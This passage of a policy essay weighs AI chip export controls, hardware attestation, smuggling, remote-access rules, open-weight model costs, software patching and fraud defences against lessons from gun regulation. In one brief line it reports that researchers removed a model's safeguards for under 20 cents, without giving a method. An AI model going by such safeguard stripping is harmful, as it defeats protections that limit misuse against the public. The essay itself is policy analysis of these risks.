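Chips do better than gun frames on three of the four tests for a chokepoint. Nobody can train a leading model without a large number of them. Supply is concentrated, since Nvidia designs most of the best chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Substitutes are also poor. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of analyses by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that China's Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chips are weak on the fourth test, which is whether dangerous orders can be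 told from innocent ones. A seller can't know what a customer will train, so the American rules depend mainly on who the customer is and where the chips will be.

These strengths apply to training a model. Every gun needs a receiver, but a developer needs a huge stock of chips only once, to train the model. After it is published, anyone can copy it, and someone who wants to misuse it only has to run it. In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei presented chip controls mainly as a way to stop authoritarian governments from building more powerful models than America's. He expected them to help against misuse only indirectly, by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. That seems right, since the controls can't restrict a model that is already public.

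### Putting the control inside the chip

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an April 2026 paper by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes extending control to models after their release. Gomes argues that export controls work reasonably well on physical, traceable goods, such as the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but failed against encryption in the 1990s because people could copy the code. Since weights are more like encryption, he wants governments to regulate the hardware that runs them.

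The basic tool is attestation. A manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key inside each chip, and the chip uses it to sign statements about itself, such as which chip it is and what software it has loaded. Anyone with the matching public key can check, even from another country, that a statement came from a genuine chip and that nobody has altered it. FlexHEG, a design that Gomes discusses, would add a second processor in a tamper-proof casing. This processor could confirm that a company had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power, without revealing the model.

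Gomes proposes three initial rules. Chips would log every training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only on chips that could prove which copy they were running, so that nobody could secretly make more copies. Chips would have to check in periodically or lose some of their capability.

The second rule is hard to reconcile with his defence of openness. It could work for a company's closed model, but a model that anyone can download has no official copy, and people could run it on chips without the new hardware. The first rule, his log, would miss the training that matters most for misuse. Gomes reports that researchers removed a model's safeguards for less than 20 cents, and he criticises European law for the same gap, because such small changes fall below its thresholds.

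Chips already in use are also a problem, as old kits and printers are for gun regulators. Gomes replies that the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals also allowed years for the transition, and that the share of ungoverned chips would shrink as new ones replaced them. This is a good answer for training, because developers who want to stay at the frontier must keep buying new chips, but a weaker one for misuse, because old chips can still run new models.

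The technology isn't ready for the largest systems either. Most existing secure-computing systems protect ordinary processors, but AI companies use graphics chips, which ran language models about twelve times faster on average in a test that Gomes cites. Researchers are still working out how to prove how much computing went into a large training run without exposing a company's secrets. Controls could still work on machines that are never online, since a chip could check its own licence locally and slow down when the licence expired.

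*The Open-Weight Paradox* cites warnings that governments could use safety controls on chips to shut down computing they found politically inconvenient, and that even allies might hesitate to buy chips with a remote off-switch. Gomes would require several parties to approve any shutdown, as with the launch controls on nuclear weapons, and would make the rules expire unless legislators renewed them. These conditions are sensible, but a government could abandon them once every new chip had the switch.

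### Smuggled chips

Today's export controls rely heavily on paperwork, which smugglers falsify. *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a December 2025 press release from the US Department of Justice, describes a case in which a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the owner and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Their shipping documents misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. More than $50 million in funding came by wire transfer from China.

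Prosecutors also allege that workers in American warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with labels from a fake company. Attestation would help with this, since a new label doesn't change the key inside the chip. But the operators of a Chinese data centre don't have to comply with an American official's request to check a chip, so the key would be of limited use unless the chip also needed a licence that expired.

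Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the chips alleged to have been smuggled in indictments and press investigations, and finds almost 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. After allowing for undiscovered smuggling and false allegations, it estimates a total of 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's AI computing power. The range is wide largely because Epoch has to guess what share of smuggling is discovered. Its central assumption, about a quarter, is based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

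Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI.

If a third of China's computing power is smuggled, many chips are getting past the controls, but the controls may still be reducing the total. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Without the controls, Chinese companies could have bought chips openly and would probably have bought more. The higher price slows an industry that wants hundreds of thousands of chips, but it matters much less to someone who wants a handful. Epoch's list of smuggling cases ranges from an alleged diversion of about 80,000 chips in Supermicro servers to a college student with six chips.

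Fortune (2026) counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China, and reports that the transfers have continued. Most of the money came from two companies, one that makes chip-manufacturing equipment and one that sells chip-design software, so the total is weak evidence of how often AI chip smugglers are punished.

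The government has also changed which chips it tries to keep from China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse to license sales there of the H200, one of the chips that Hao Global smuggled. Exporters may now get permission to send it to China.

### Renting chips in another country

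Chinese companies could also rent time on American chips in foreign data centres, which Epoch described in April 2026 as generally legal. A rule that took effect on 19 November closed much of this gap. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

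The threshold is 12 million units of a performance measure called TPP. That is about 760 high-end chips, based on the law firm Perkins Coie's explanation of an earlier rule, which equated 790 million units with roughly 50,000 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing the work among its own sites. A Chinese company might still be able to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators.

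The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporters file reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties such as import restrictions, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

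The same rule formally removed model weights from the list of controlled exports. American policy on both AI and guns has shifted from controlling information towards controlling physical objects, though less so for guns, since openly posting a printable gun file still requires a licence.

### What it takes to run a released model

Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the July dispute, is one of the largest that anyone can download, but it runs on far fewer than 760 chips. The chipmaker AMD ran it on one server with eight data-centre chips. In July 2026 Hyperstack, which rents out computing power, ran it on 32 H100s, a 2022 chip design, for $64 an hour. Both companies have an interest in making this look easy. Northflank, a hosting company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production use, but that is for serving many customers at once, which an attacker would not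 need to do.

At Hyperstack's price, eight hours would cost $512. A data centre could run more than twenty copies of K3 on this scale for Chinese companies without reaching the November threshold. The rule doesn't apply to a criminal in a country without an arms embargo who rents a server under a personal name.

The rental company is a better place for a check than the border, because it can ask who its customers are and close their accounts. But it usually can't tell what they are asking a model to do without inspecting their data, which honest customers would have good reason to resent.

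Even this check doesn't apply to smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers often tune small models to do well on the standard tests used in this comparison, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. The figures are also more than a year old. More recently, Epoch AI found that the best open models of any size had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

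*The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that a model running on one gaming card will match GLM 5.2, a large open model, in roughly 18 months. This is one speaker's prediction, but it is in line with the earlier trend.

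If the trend continues, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could be available on a home computer about a year later. To stop people from running a model with that ability, a government would then have to regulate gaming cards the way American law regulates gun receivers, and it would be too late for the cards people already own.

Chips would still limit the scale of misuse. One gaming card can run only a few copies of a small model at a time, but a campaign against thousands of targets might need a data centre. Controls on large amounts of computing power could make some attacks smaller or slower, even if they couldn't stop one person from using a model.

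### Attacks on software

The law can single out a gun's receiver because people who aren't making or repairing guns rarely need one. A hacker needs a computer, an internet connection and some online accounts. Billions of people use the same things, so no supplier could recognise a hacker's order, and a hacker who lost one account could open another. Experience with gun kits offers little help here because hacking requires no special part that could carry a serial number.

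Defenders instead protect the target by patching, or correcting, faulty software. Once a computer's owner installs the patch, attacks that depend on that fault no longer work, whichever AI model the attacker used. Gun policy has no comparable measure, since nobody can protect every potential victim from bullets.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from a foreign-policy think tank, argues that governments should put more effort into this kind of defence and less into restricting access to models. It responds to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. One researcher estimated that open models were 6 to 9 months behind, so the essay predicted an open equivalent within a year. It points out that finding flaws doesn't fix them, and that organisations already struggle to keep up with reports of flaws.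 The Trump administration had also proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The essay also suggests monitoring networks for unusual behaviour, which can reveal an intruder using an unreported flaw.

Anthropic first gave Mythos only to a group of companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. This restriction was meant to help repair, whereas the essay presents restriction and repair as competing for money and attention. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right in this case. Holding back a model for a few months does little good unless defenders use the time to patch, and patching is easier if attackers don't yet have the model.

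### The race between repair and attack

Suppose security researchers use AI models to check software that runs a large share of the world's websites, and they find a critical flaw. They report it privately to the developers, who publish a fix.

A fix doesn't protect a website until somebody installs it. Publishing the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. AI can speed up that comparison. It can also help large organisations test and install the fix, but it doesn't help the owner of a small website who hasn't heard that a fix exists.

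News of the flaw might also leak before the fix is ready, and attackers could then use AI to exploit it before sites are repaired. Website owners could limit access until they had installed the fix, but that would turn away ordinary visitors too.

The defenders in this example have an advantage because people who want to fix the flaw find it first. Real cases would support the July letter's claim that capable models help defenders if most of them went this way. If criminals found the flaw first, no patch would exist when the attacks began, and website owners might learn about the flaw only from the damage.

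### Fraud

Software patches don't help much against fraud, which often works by persuading a person to send money. A model running on ordinary equipment can write convincing messages, imitate a relative's voice and keep up conversations with many people at once.

The fraudster does need somewhere to send the money, and this may be the closest equivalent to a gun's receiver in either kind of crime. Banks need licences and generally have to identify the people who open accounts. They can show a customer the name on the receiving account, delay a large first payment to a stranger, or freeze money before the fraudster moves it on. These checks work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message. But they inconvenience honest customers, so a bank has to decide how many legitimate payments to delay to stop a fraudulent one.

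Fraudsters get around identity checks much as criminals get around background checks on gun buyers, by paying someone with a clean record to open the account. They can also ask victims for cryptocurrency or gift cards, which is another example of displacement.

AI makes some identity checks less reliable, particularly those that depend on a photograph, a video call or a familiar voice. Banks and employers can rely more on things a model can't generate, such as the signed data in a passport's chip or a physical security key. An employee who gets an urgent call that sounds like the chief executive asking for a money transfer can hang up and ring back on a number the company already has.
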